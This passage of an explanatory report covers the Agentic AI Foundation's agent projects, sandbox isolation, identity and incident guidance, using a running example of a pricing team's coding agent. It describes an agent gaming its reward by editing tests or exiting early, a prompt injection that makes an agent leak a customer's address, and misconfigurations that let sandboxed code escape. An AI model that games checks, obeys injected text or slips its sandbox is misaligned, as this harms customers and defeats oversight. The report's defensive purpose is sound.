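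Turing also sorted 500 failed tool calls by cause. In 51%, the agent chose the right tool but gave it wrong inputs, for example "admin" as a role where the calendar only accepts "owner". It picked the wrong tool in 23% and made correct calls in the wrong order in 18%. The remaining 8% were timeouts, login problems and similar errors. This suggests that practice filling in tool inputs would help more than practice choosing tools. However, Turing does not name the models or give the number of attempts behind the success rates, and it has an interest in showing that agents need more training.

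There is less evidence of OpenEnv's use in training. Its tutorials show how to train a model to play Wordle and the number puzzle 2048, and the pelican and watercolour projects are also small experiments. In the foundation's announcement, Ben Burtenshaw of Hugging Face said that the committee's members had built and used the software at their companies, including Microsoft and Reflection, but he did not name a model trained with it.

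Developers of training software have at least made OpenEnv easy to adopt. Its project page lists integrations with TRL, TorchForge, Unsloth, SkyRL and several other systems. Kolavi and colleagues counted more than 4,000 MCP-compatible environments on Hugging Face Spaces in May, though that figure does not show how many people train with them. OpenEnv had 1,902 GitHub stars at the end of that month, according to Ecosyste.ms, but stars measure interest more than use.

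Server capacity should not be an obstacle to training with OpenEnv. Kolavi and colleagues give the example of a training step with 64 tasks and eight attempts at each, which needs 512 environments at once. In the benchmark they report, an OpenEnv server with eight processor cores handled 2,048 sessions, and two large machines together handled 16,384. The free tier of Hugging Face Spaces handled 128, enough to try out an environment but too few for that training step. These tests measured how well the server passes messages, and running the agent's code usually takes longer than that.

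Hugging Face and the other maintainers still call OpenEnv experimental and warn users to expect bugs, missing features and interface changes. One page of the August documentation uses two names, `done` and `terminated`, for the flag that ends an episode. The stable version in August was 0.4.1, and a team that built an environment with it would have been several releases behind by late October. The maintainers advise environment authors to record the exact version of each piece of software their environment uses.

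### Verifiers, NeMo Gym and Harbor

Kolavi and colleagues built the same environments in OpenEnv and five other libraries. They found that a developer can build the same environment in any of the six, and that the choice is mostly a matter of convenience. All seven authors work at Hugging Face and two maintain OpenEnv, but the group does not present it as the best.

| | OpenEnv | Verifiers | NeMo Gym |
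|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Committee, now under the foundation | Prime Intellect | Nvidia |
| Where it runs | On a separate server | Inside the training program | On a separate server |
| Tasks | The developer supplies them | Works with Hugging Face datasets | The developer prepares files in a set format |
| Reward | A rubric inside the environment, at each step | A rubric inside the environment | A separate check after the episode |
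| Training | Connects to other companies' systems | Pairs with Prime Intellect's system | Fits closely with Nvidia's system |

Where the environment runs makes the biggest difference. Verifiers starts a new environment in under a millisecond because it only has to create an object in a program that is already running. But the environment must then use the same software versions as the training system, and a crash in one can bring down the other. Kolavi and colleagues recommend running the environment on a separate server for tasks that run code or a browser, and running it inside an existing program for games, mathematics and other text-based tasks.

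Verifiers would also get the pricing team started faster. Prime Intellect's *Environments* covers uses from single questions to agents that use tools over many turns, including datasets and rubrics. When the researchers asked Claude to build a Wordle environment in each of the six libraries, it finished within minutes in Verifiers but needed extra rounds in OpenEnv to set up the container and deployment. OpenEnv is the better choice for a team that expects to change training systems or wants others to use its environment with their own.

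Harbor, from the Laude Institute, is harder to compare. It runs agents on tasks to evaluate them and can record their attempts for training. The researchers looked at it but left it out of their comparison, along with other projects that had a different purpose or worked at a different level.

OpenEnv's backers would rather connect to these libraries than replace them. The June post describes OpenEnv as a layer underneath Verifiers, Harbor and others. Also in June, Burtenshaw proposed a command that would import a Verifiers environment by generating a wrapper around it. If this works well, the pricing team could write its task in Verifiers and still share it through OpenEnv. However, someone would have to keep the wrapper up to date when either library changes.

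### What open environments offer smaller developers

The largest laboratories train their models to work with their own harnesses. Hugging Face says this is one reason Claude Code and Codex keep improving. It argues that developers of open models cannot do the same without shared tools, because their users combine any model with any harness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a part of OpenEnv meant to address this problem by connecting training systems to environments through tool calls like those a harness would make.

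Smaller developers also lack the environments themselves. According to Kolavi and colleagues, Alibaba trained its open model Qwen3 on about 20 general types of task, and used 20,000 environments in parallel to train its successor for coding. Few university groups or start-ups could build a varied collection on that scale by themselves. With a common interface, they can divide the work. One group could build a calendar environment and another a code-repair environment, and a third could use both to train its model.

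Microsoft's *The durable asset is the loop you own. OpenEnv is its protocol* extends the argument to ordinary companies. A company that rents a model can lose access to it or see a competitor rent the same one, but it keeps the environments and scoring rules that describe its own work. Microsoft sells a platform for training models in such environments, so it has a commercial interest in this advice.

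Open environments don't supply computing power, and large laboratories can download them too. Those laboratories may even benefit more, because they can afford more attempts at each task. The strongest argument for OpenEnv is therefore that it lowers the cost of getting started, which helps small teams whether or not they catch up with the leading laboratories.

The team also has to judge whether a stranger's environment is any good. OpenEnv's validation command checks that an environment has the declared parts and responds properly, so the pricing environment with its unprotected tests would pass. In June, Hugging Face announced plans for automatic quality checks, including whether a model learns from an environment. Until such checks exist, a developer should read the scoring code and a sample of highly rewarded attempts before starting a long run.

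Public environments also increase the risk of contamination, where a model trains on tasks that are later used to test it. The Terminal-Bench 2 wrapper makes it as easy to train on the benchmark as to evaluate with it. A model trained on those tasks could score well by remembering solutions, and its score would no longer indicate how it handles new tasks. Some rival libraries track which tasks are for training and which are for testing, but OpenEnv leaves this to the developer.

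A separate set of tasks is not enough if the scoring is flawed. OpenEnv's documentation recommends using the same rubric for training and evaluation, to have "one source of truth". An agent that had learned to edit the pricing tests would then score 0.85 on unfamiliar functions too, and the evaluation would wrongly show an improvement. To find out whether the agent can repair a function, the team would have to keep some functions unpublished and check the agent's repairs with tests it can neither see nor change.

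## OpenSandbox: isolated machines for agents to run in

To score a repair, the pricing team's environment has to run code that a model wrote seconds earlier and no person has read. On the programmer's own laptop, such code could do damage even if it isn't malicious. The command `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` normally empties one folder, but if `BUILD_DIR` is blank, it starts deleting from the top of the disk. Packages the agent installs may also run their own code during installation.

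A sandbox limits what a bad command can reach, whether or not anyone has read the command. The programmer could also approve every command by hand, but one repair can take dozens of commands, and people who see that many requests tend to stop reading them.

Infrastructure teams used to prepare isolated machines in advance. As the Agentic AI Foundation points out, agents now request them, and an agent needs one in the middle of a task. Sandbox providers have different APIs for these requests, so an agent written for one provider needs changes before it can use another. OpenSandbox's common commands are meant to make those changes unnecessary.

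### The client, the server, the runtime and execd

| Part | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Client library | With the harness | Turns a programmer's calls into requests |
| Server | On a machine the team controls | Creates, pauses, renews and deletes sandboxes |
| Runtime | Docker on one machine, or Kubernetes across many | Starts and stops the containers |
| execd | Inside each sandbox | Runs commands, and reads and writes files |

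OpenSandbox's architecture page lists client libraries for Python, JavaScript, Java, C# and Go. OpenSandbox also has a command-line program, `osb`, and an MCP server that lets Claude Code or Cursor create a sandbox and work in it with ordinary tool calls.

The OpenSandbox server checks each request and passes it to a runtime, either Docker or Kubernetes. The administrator chooses the runtime for the whole server, so the agent doesn't select it or need to identify it.

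Execd, short for "execution daemon", is a program that runs in the background. The server copies it into each new container and changes the start-up procedure so that execd runs alongside the user's own program. A team can therefore use an ordinary container image, the file from which a container starts, without preparing it for OpenSandbox. The harness sends commands to execd, which returns the output as it appears. Execd can also keep a shell session open, so that a change of folder in one command still applies in the next.

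The sandbox protocol specifies these exchanges in four files, according to PyTorchKR's *Docker와 Kubernetes를 같은 API로 다루는 에이전트 샌드박스 OpenSandbox, AAIF 프로젝트로 합류* (2026). The files cover the life cycle of a sandbox, the work inside it, diagnostics, and outbound network rules. Another company could write its own runtime and keep the same protocol. The protocol is mostly neutral between suppliers, but one of its options for attaching storage is specific to Alibaba Cloud.

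### One sandbox from creation to deletion

Suppose the pricing team's harness needs somewhere to run the failing discount test. It could send the server this request:

```json
{
  "image": {"uri": "python:3.11-slim"},
  "entrypoint": ["sleep", "infinity"],
  "timeout": 600,
  "resourceLimits": {"cpu": "500m", "memory": "512Mi"},
  "networkPolicy": {
    "defaultAction": "deny",
    "egress": [
      {"action": "allow", "target": "pypi.org"},
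      {"action": "allow", "target": "files.pythonhosted.org"}
    ]
  }
}
```

The request is for a container with Python 3.11, half a processor core and 512 mebibytes of memory, for at most ten minutes. The `sleep` command only keeps the container running. The network policy blocks all outbound traffic except to the two addresses that Python's package installer needs. Such lists are easy to get wrong. A sample policy in OpenSandbox's security guide from April 2026 allows the first address but not the second, so the installer could look up a package but not download it.

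The server replies at once with an identifier, an expiry time and the state `Pending`. It creates the container in the background, and the harness checks the state until it changes to `Running` or `Failed`. The harness then uploads the project's files through execd, installs the test software and runs the discount test. The output goes back to the model, and the agent's usual loop continues inside the sandbox until the test passes.

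The harness has to copy out the repaired file before deleting the sandbox, because deletion destroys everything that exists only inside it. If the harness crashes first, the server deletes the sandbox when the ten minutes are up. With Docker, the server restores these timers after it restarts. The harness can renew the expiry time for a longer job.

The programmer may want to look at the repair before the agent continues, so the harness can also pause the sandbox. The two runtimes handle the same pause request differently. Docker freezes the container with its programs still in memory. Kubernetes saves the container's files as a new image, frees the machine, and later builds a container from that image under the old identifier. The files survive, but a web server the agent was running would have to start again, so an agent tested only on Docker could fail on Kubernetes. Snapshots, which let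 a team start new sandboxes from a saved one, worked only with Docker as of August.

### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, files and devices. A program must send the kernel a request, known as a system call, to open a file or send data. How strongly a sandbox isolates code depends largely on which kernel handles those calls.

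An ordinary container uses the host's kernel, which lets the code inside see only the container's own files and processes. This isolation slows the code very little. But a flaw in the kernel, or in the program that starts containers (runc is Docker's standard one), may let the code escape the container.

gVisor puts a substitute kernel, called the Sentry, between the code and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary program that reproduces the Linux system calls from scratch and never passes the code's own calls to the host, as gVisor's introduction to its security explains. If the code asks for its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table. It makes a limited set of calls to the host when it needs information from there. An attacker would normally have to break the Sentry and then find a flaw in the host as well. However, software that depends on a kernel feature missing from gVisor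 will not work.

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and the processor's hardware helps separate it from the host. Kata Containers runs containers inside small virtual machines. Amazon built Firecracker, a program for running such machines, for services that execute many customers' code on shared hardware. In the paper *Firecracker*, Amazon's engineers write that they could not accept the traditional choice between secure but heavy virtual machines and light but less secure containers.

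| Isolation | Kernel the code uses | In OpenSandbox | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's | Default | A kernel flaw may expose the host |
| gVisor | A substitute program | Optional | Slower file and network access, and some software fails |
| Kata Containers | Its own | Optional | Slower start and more memory |
| Firecracker, through Kata | Its own | Optional, for Kubernetes | Slower start and more setup |

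According to AgentPedia's guide *OpenSandbox*, the administrator chooses the isolation for a whole server. An agent cannot ask for a virtual machine for one suspicious script, and a team that wants two levels of isolation needs two servers. OpenSandbox doesn't install gVisor or Kata. The guide warns that a server can pass its health check even when the intended runtime isn't active, so the administrator has to test the runtime separately.

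According to *Kata Containers vs gVisor*, by the hosting company Northflank, Kata adds 150 to 300 milliseconds to a sandbox's startup and then handles files and network traffic at nearly normal speed. gVisor starts within milliseconds but slows work with many file or network operations by 10% to 30%. On these figures, Kata is faster for such work when it takes more than about three seconds.

gVisor does better on very short jobs and on those that mostly calculate. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no added cost for reading and writing memory once a program has it. Its makers also argue, in gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, that small virtual machines use a lot of memory even when idle. This matters little to one programmer, but a laboratory that keeps hundreds of sandboxes open for training would notice.

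OpenSandbox's README advertises a creation time of 64 milliseconds. PyTorchKR notes that this is the median for sandboxes created one after another on two machines that already had the necessary files. When the testers sent 20 requests at a time, only 51 of 100 succeeded. The pricing team's single agent would never have this problem, but a training system that creates many sandboxes at once would need to retry many requests or use more machines. PyTorchKR also reports that the project has added a Firecracker-based option called Fast Sandbox since March.

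### What a sandbox can and cannot stop

Stronger isolation protects against only some of the harm an agent can do. Suppose the pricing team's agent installs a package that contains hostile code.

| Harm | Isolation | Network rules | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting files on the host | Normally stops it | No effect | The team has given the sandbox access to the files |
| Sending private code to a stranger | No effect on files already inside | Stop it if they block the destination | The code leaves through a permitted address |
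| Misusing a password the team gave the agent | No effect | Can restrict where the agent uses it | The agent misuses it at the right address |

If the hostile package deleted everything inside the sandbox, the harness would only have to create another one and upload the project again. But a team with a large project may prefer to mount its folder, which makes the real folder on the host available inside the sandbox. The package could then delete the real files, even if the sandbox were a virtual machine, because the team has given the sandbox permission to write there.

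The April security guide advises against mounting `/var/run/docker.sock`, the connection programs use to control Docker. Code with access to it could start a new container with the host's whole disk attached.

Isolation does not keep the project's code private, because the sandbox needs a copy to test. Network rules can keep that copy from leaving the sandbox. OpenSandbox enforces them with an egress sidecar, a small companion program that filters the sandbox's outbound traffic. In its simpler mode, the sidecar blocks name lookups for forbidden sites. A program that already has a site's numerical address doesn't need a lookup, so a stricter mode also checks those addresses.

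Data can still leave through a permitted site. If the team allows GitHub so that the agent can download a library, a script may be able to upload the pricing code to an attacker's GitHub account. The filter also covers only the sandbox. Test output goes back to the model, so if the harness runs outside the sandbox and can send e-mail, a prompt injection in that output could lead the model to e-mail private data.

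The team might also give the agent a password for the bug tracker so that it can comment on the customer's complaint. OpenSandbox's Credential Vault keeps the real password out of the sandbox, so the hostile package cannot steal it. According to *OpenSandbox Credential Vault*, code inside the sandbox gets only a dummy value. When that code sends a request, the sidecar intercepts it and inserts the real password if the address, request type and path match the team's rules. OpenSandbox's August architecture page still labelled interception of encrypted traffic as experimental, so a team should test it first.

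Even if the team permits the agent to add comments but not delete them, the package could still post the customer's private details in a public comment. The vault cannot distinguish that request from a proper one. Preventing the leak requires a more limited account on the tracker or a person who approves each comment.

Other sandbox makers divide the work similarly. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices*, OpenShell uses network controls against data leaks, file controls against tampering with system files, and process controls against attempts to gain extra privileges. OpenShell blocks every outbound connection by default, whereas OpenSandbox adds its filter only when a request includes a network policy. If the pricing team left `networkPolicy` out of its request, the package could contact any site that the server's network allowed.

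### Default settings and known flaws

An administrator needs to change several OpenSandbox settings before running a stranger's code, although the project's architecture page lists "secure defaults" among its design principles. Sandboxes run in ordinary containers by default, and the April configuration guide gives Docker's default network mode as `host`, in which the sandbox shares the host's network connection. The safer `bridge` mode gives the sandbox a separate network and is required for the outbound filter. According to the April security guide, a request can also mount any folder on the host unless the administrator has listed the permitted ones.

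An API key, a password sent with each request, controls access to the OpenSandbox server. In April, a server without a key accepted nearly all requests from anyone who could reach it. According to later documentation, the server will not start without a key unless the administrator types "YES" or sets a variable to accept the risk. This is a sensible safeguard, though a developer in a hurry can still bypass it. The documentation also recommends setting a key, citing a security report, issue 750.

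Together, these settings could let code bypass the isolation. If a server uses host networking and has no key or list of permitted folders, code in one sandbox could request a second sandbox with the programmer's home folder mounted. It could then read or delete the real files without exploiting any flaw in Docker or the kernel. gVisor or Kata might not prevent this, because the server would be carrying out a request that its settings allow.

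The outbound filter needs protection too. A harness can change its rules while a sandbox is running, for example to block the package sites after installation. Authentication for these changes is optional. With Docker, the sandbox shares the filter's network, so without authentication the hostile package might be able to loosen the rules that restrict it.

Some vulnerabilities are in the software OpenSandbox runs on. Docker's *CVE-2025-52881* describes a flaw in runc that could make it write to sensitive system files and give an attacker extra privileges. Developers of two similar programs, crun and youki, planned to release fixes together with runc's. Containers run by an unprivileged user were not vulnerable to this form of attack. Updating only OpenSandbox would not have fixed the flaw, because runc is part of the host's container software.

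Researchers have found ways to escape both containers and virtual machines, often through configuration mistakes, so stronger isolation lowers the risk but does not eliminate it. Most of the evidence about OpenSandbox's own defences comes from its documentation and guides based on it. These describe what the defences should do, and an outside team's attempts to break them would be stronger evidence. According to AgentPedia, the project signs its release images, so a team can check that nobody has altered a download.

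### Release, adoption and other sandboxes

Alibaba first released OpenSandbox in December 2025, although some articles say March 2026. The catalogue entry *OpenSandbox* gives December 17, and PyTorchKR also dates the release to the end of that year. A copy of the project's GitHub page from early January already has installation instructions and lists Kubernetes support as planned. Repo Explainer's *OpenSandbox* says that Alibaba released the project on March 1 and counts 3,845 GitHub stars within 72 hours, then more than 8,300 two weeks later, so March is when many developers noticed it.

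There are few public signs that OpenSandbox is in regular use. FastGPT, a platform for building AI applications, includes it as a sandbox provider in its deployment file, so another project has integrated it. OpenSandbox's documentation has examples for Claude Code, Codex and other agents, but these do not show that the agents' makers use it. OpenSandbox also appears in the CNCF Landscape, a broad catalogue of cloud software published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, but a listing there does not make it a CNCF project.

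The code has moved from Alibaba's GitHub account to the project's own, but in late October several of the packages that developers install still had Alibaba in their names. Renaming them may take longer than moving the repository did, because existing users would have to change their code.

E2B, Daytona and Modal rent out sandboxes that they run themselves, so a team doesn't have to maintain a server. According to Architecture Maps' *E2B*, an outside description from March 2026, each E2B sandbox is a Firecracker virtual machine that starts in about 150 milliseconds and can run for up to 24 hours. E2B therefore provides stronger isolation than OpenSandbox does by default. E2B's software, like OpenSandbox's, is open source.

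Docker's own sandboxes also run the agent in a virtual machine, where it can install any software and use administrator commands. A proxy on the host adds passwords to outbound requests, as OpenSandbox's vault does, and according to Docker's documentation, the agent cannot read them. For a programmer who wants to protect one laptop, Docker's sandboxes probably take less configuration than an OpenSandbox server with Kata.

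OpenSandbox makes more sense for a company that wants to run sandboxes on its own machines and might later move from Docker to Kubernetes. Its common protocol does not yet solve the wider problem the foundation describes, because the two built-in runtimes cover systems a team runs itself, while the rental services have their own APIs. TMTPost suggests that OpenSandbox could become a worldwide standard, as MCP did. For that to happen, the rental services would have to adopt the protocol, or other developers would have to write and maintain runtimes that translate it for each service.

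## How the four projects work together on one task

Suppose the pricing team trains an open model to repair broken functions, then lets it work on real customer complaints. All four projects could help, but the team would have to connect some of them itself. The Agentic AI Foundation's announcement describes no links between them. In the table, "documented" means that a project or company explains how to connect the parts, and "possible" means that the parts appear to fit but the team would have to join them.

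| Connection | What passes across it | Status | Who can inspect, limit or stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training system and OpenEnv | Repairs one way, test results and rewards the other | Documented | The training team can read each episode and end the run |
| OpenEnv and OpenSandbox | Code to run, then its output | Possible | The environment's author sets limits; the sandbox administrator can delete the sandbox |
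| Harness and model, through Open Responses | Messages, tool calls and results | Documented | The harness can log calls and refuse those it would run itself; whoever hosts the model can cut off access |
| Harness and skill | Instructions and scripts | Documented | A reviewer can read the folder; the harness can ask for approval before it runs a script |
| Harness and OpenSandbox | Commands and files, then output | Documented | The harness can refuse a command; network rules limit the code; the administrator can delete the sandbox |
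| Skill and OpenSandbox | The skill's needs, such as Python and git | Possible | The team chooses what to install in the sandbox |

### Training on broken functions

During training, OpenEnv supplies the task. The training system normally runs the model itself, because adjusting the weights requires the exact tokens the model produced. It therefore has little use for Open Responses.

The team could add OpenSandbox in two ways. The simpler way is to run the whole environment, which is already a container, inside a sandbox. But the agent's code would then run beside the tests and the scoring rule, and might be able to change them. The other way is to keep the environment outside and have it request a new sandbox for each repair. The environment uploads the function with a clean copy of the tests, runs the tests and calculates the reward from the output. This takes more programming but prevents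 the agent's code from accessing the scoring rule. A bad repair could still interfere with the tests while they run, for example by exiting early with a success code.

The team also has to decide how the model learns house rules, such as adding a line to the change log. If the reward includes a point for that line, the model's weights may come to encode the habit, and changing the rule later could require more training. If the model instead trains with the `fix-failing-test` skill in its context, it practises following written instructions that the team can edit. The skill format doesn't cover training, so the team would have to copy the skill's folder into the environment and load it there.

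When training ends, the team moves the weights to a server that can answer requests. The reward is used only in training, so the agent's work on a real complaint isn't scored unless the team adds a check. The agent can keep using the same tools if its OpenEnv environment offered them through MCP.

### Working on a real complaint

A customer reports that an order total is wrong. The team's harness could be goose, an open-source agent that can edit, run and test code with any language model. Goose runs on the team's own computers, so the programmer can watch a session and interrupt it.

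Through MCP, goose can read the complaint in the bug tracker and later post a comment there. The tracker's owner decides which functions to offer and can log or refuse each call.

AGENTS.md is a project file that lists where the relevant code is, which commands a coding agent should run and which files need special care. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that, in five controlled tests, such a file reduced the agent's token use, working time and unnecessary code changes. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small.

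People confuse AGENTS.md with a skill because both can contain the same sentence. The agent normally reads a project's AGENTS.md at the start of every session there. It opens a skill only for a matching task, and can use the same skill in other projects. "Never edit the test files" applies to every job in the pricing project, so it belongs in AGENTS.md, while the five steps for repairing a failing test belong in the skill. A model can ignore either file, so the team should also make the tests read-only in the sandbox.

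The harness next requests a sandbox from OpenSandbox to run the tests. Here the team could find that the sandbox lacks a tool the skill needs. The skill's compatibility field lists "Python and git", but the sandbox request in the earlier example uses `python:3.11-slim`, a small image without git. The field is ordinary text, and OpenSandbox does not use it to choose an image. The skill's permission to run git may not carry over either, because it names the harness's own command-line tool, while commands for the sandbox may go through a different one. Docker has tried to keep such settings together. Version 3 of its Sandbox Kit Spec puts an agent's permissions inside the container image, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

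The agent finds that the wrong total comes from a tax rate provided by another company. With A2A, it can ask that company's agent to investigate and follow the task's progress. The pricing team can inspect the messages and limit what it sends, but the tax company controls its agent's tools and can stop that agent.

The team's agent could also use MCP to connect to the tax company, for example to call a function that returns the rate for Germany, but it would then decide for itself what to do with the number. A2A lets it ask the tax company's agent why the rate is wrong and leave that agent to choose the steps, which may include using MCP to look at its own company's records.

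A larger company would probably put a gateway between its agents and everything they connect to. One such gateway, agentgateway, handles traffic to models and tools, as well as A2A messages between agents. Its administrators can require a login, set a shared token budget and switch to another model server when one fails.

Agent Router also connects applications to models and MCP tools, and runs on Envoy, an established program for directing network traffic. Its operators can manage access, routing and usage for every team. The two gateways overlap, so the pricing team would probably choose one, and the team's use of A2A is a reason to choose agentgateway.

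Open Responses defines the format of requests but does not transmit them, so neither gateway replaces it. A gateway may expect a different format, so the team has to check that its harness, gateway and model server all support the same one.

Blocking an agent at the gateway is a convenient way to cut off further replies from the model and further tool calls through the gateway. But a command already running in the sandbox continues until it finishes or someone deletes the sandbox, and the tax company's agent may carry on with its task.

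*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, recommends ways to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent. It also recommends a monitored gateway for network access, single-use machines, and limits on which channels agents use to communicate with each other. The foundation's projects can supply many of these, but the team would still have to write the emergency routine that blocks the gateway, deletes the sandbox and cancels the request to the tax company.

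### Who acted, and with whose permission

Suppose the team gave the agent the programmer's own account on the tracker. A complaint contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying another customer's address into a public comment. The programmer is listed as the comment's author in the tracker's log. OpenSandbox's vault could have kept the password secret, but the comment would still have come from the programmer's account.

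None of the four new projects gives the agent a standard way to prove its identity. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Companies can do much of this with existing standards. SPIFFE gives a running program an identity it can prove, and OAuth 2.0 lets a user grant limited access without sharing a password. agentgateway supports ID-JAG, a newer OAuth extension that lets a company control its agents' access to outside services from one place.

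A customer's own agent is a harder case because the shop has little control over the agent's identity and may not be able to tell it from a person, especially if the customer has shared a password. The login-standards group FIDO is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes this work as early-stage.

Permissions must also stay limited when one agent passes a task to another. If the pricing agent may read one complaint, the tax company's agent should not gain access to all of them. A draft specification called Transaction Tokens aims to pass permissions along a chain of agents and narrow them at each step. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body for login standards, warned NIST in March that people and agents expect finer control than today's still-maturing identity systems can provide.

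A proven identity does not show that anyone agreed to the comment. The four projects leave most questions of consent to the harness, which can ask the programmer before each action. People soon stop reading frequent requests, and NIST notes that attackers already exploit this habit by sending login prompts until a victim approves one. One remedy is a "flight plan", NIST's term for a plan for the whole task that the user approves in advance. For the tax repair, the programmer could allow the agent to change one function and post a private comment, but require a new request for anything public.

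MCP comes closest to a shared method for asking people for approval or information. Its July 2026 version lets an agent pause for a person's approval without keeping a connection open, and an older feature, elicitation, lets the user supply missing information. MCP's guidance warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, because a dishonest request could ask for a password. For companies, agentgateway supports ID-JAG, which removes the need for each user to consent. This is reasonable for accounts that the company owns, but it means an administrator decides for everyone, and it does not help the customer whose address appeared in the comment. Outside the foundation, FIDO and the identity company iProov are among those building ways to confirm human approval, according to *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026).

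### What to keep, and who pays

To find out how the address got into the comment, the team needs more than the tracker's log. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, reproducing an agent's run requires the model's responses, the results from its tools, the state of the system, the permissions in force and any human decisions. Open Responses has a format for the model's responses and tool results, but the harness has to save them. If the team follows the agencies' advice to use single-use machines, it should copy the logs out of the sandbox before deleting it. None of the four projects specifies how long to keep the logs.

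Other work covers parts of this record. Developers can export goose sessions through OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data, and examine the agent's tool calls afterwards. The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP) records approvals, overrides and handovers in a written form that others can verify. The foundation has published an article on CHAP but does not list the protocol among its ten projects. One of the ten practices in the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is to collect, retain and analyse evidence.

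Who must compensate the customer would depend on contracts and the law of the country concerned, because technical formats can't settle the question and the four projects' licences disclaim most responsibility for damage. The team deployed the agent, but the fault might also lie with the author of a skill, the maker of the model or the operator of the tracker.

Good records could affect that answer. The agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breaks the operator's rules or safeguards. This definition is for incident response and doesn't assign legal blame. The agencies count an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed, so the public comment would not normally be a control incident, but it could be if there had been no hidden text. The team would need the original complaint and the agent's messages to tell the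 two cases apart.

### NIST's work on agents

NIST mainly aims to support standards that industry writes. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, has three parts: voluntary guidelines to inform those standards, support for open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST also planned listening sessions, starting in April, about what hinders the use of agents in particular industries.

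The identity work is the most relevant to the pricing team, and it is still at an early stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents, and invited comments until April. The August post drew on those comments and promised an online resource hub and formal publications. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on October 27.

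On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that programs use in place of passwords. The guidelines cover online identity in general, but they matter for agents because anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it.

NIST's work on incidents uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for the systems it covers. The October guidance defines an SI agent as a generative model with software that lets it act through tools, which is close to the usual definition of an agent. But the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and it says only that some practices may apply to companies that deploy them. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) described the federal guidance as the most detailed yet on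 securing sandboxes during model tests.

On November 2, NIST announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. That work could clarify what the pricing team should record and whom it should notify, but courts and legislators would still have to decide questions of compensation.

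NIST is one of several bodies working on these gaps. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which produced OAuth 2.0, is developing ID-JAG and Transaction Tokens, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is working on how AI systems use the web. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less direct duplication between the two than the similar names of their groups might suggest.

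## How the Agentic AI Foundation is run and how projects enter it

The Agentic AI Foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that also looks after Linux, Kubernetes and PyTorch. CDO Magazine describes it as a directed fund, meaning a budget that members pay into for a stated purpose and that a board spends. The agreements for the Linux Foundation's other directed funds show the usual arrangement. *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, which covers a fund for an online payment protocol, allows the fund's board to amend its charter only with the Linux Foundation's approval. The protocol is part of a separate company, LF Projects, LLC. At another fund, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), each project has a technical charter that sets out who oversees the code.

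The Agentic AI Foundation appears to work the same way. Its membership terms refer to a foundation-wide charter, which covers members and money, while Open Responses has its own technical charter, which covers the specification.

### From three projects to ten

The Agentic AI Foundation opened on December 9, 2025. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI donated its first three projects and also took three of its eight Platinum memberships, the most expensive kind. The other five went to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft.

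| Announced | Project | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| December 9, 2025 | Model Context Protocol | Anthropic |
| December 9, 2025 | goose | Block |
| December 9, 2025 | AGENTS.md | OpenAI |
| June 4, 2026 | agentgateway | Solo.io, a networking software company |
| August 17, 2026 | Agent2Agent (A2A) | Google |
| September 9, 2026 | Agent Router | Bloomberg and Tetrate, within the Envoy project |
| October 22, 2026 | Agent Skills | Anthropic |
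| October 22, 2026 | Open Responses | OpenAI |
| October 22, 2026 | OpenEnv | Hugging Face |
| October 22, 2026 | OpenSandbox | Alibaba |

The three projects that joined between June and September, A2A, agentgateway and Agent Router, were already part of the Linux Foundation. Google's A2A moved there in June 2025 (THE Journal, *Linux Foundation Adopts Protocol for AI Agent Interoperability*, 2025) and absorbed a competing protocol from IBM that August (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). Agentgateway joined the Linux Foundation the same month (Linux Foundation, 2025). Agent Router, then named Envoy AI Gateway, was developed within Envoy, a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which is also part of the Linux Foundation. Of the seven projects added since the launch, only the four announced in October were new to the Linux Foundation.

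### The board, the committee and the maintainers

Mazin Gilbert, a former engineering director at Google, is the foundation's executive director. Manik Surtani, its chief technology officer, ran open source at Block and helped establish the foundation. They and their staff run it day to day, but representatives of the member companies cast the votes.

The Governing Board sets strategy and controls the money. Each Platinum member is guaranteed a seat, and the Gold members, one level down, jointly elect one representative. David Nalley of AWS has chaired the board since February 2026, and April Kyle Nassi of Google is treasurer. In July 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed representatives of seven Platinum members, and Zhong Wu of Shopify for the Gold members. It listed nobody from Block, although Block is entitled to a seat.

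The Technical Committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. The board appointed one committee member from each of the eight Platinum companies (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*), so Gold members are represented on the board but have no seat on the committee. The committee meets every two weeks, and anyone can watch the meetings live or recorded. David Soria Parra of Anthropic, a co-creator and lead maintainer of MCP, chairs the committee, and the co-chair comes from Microsoft.

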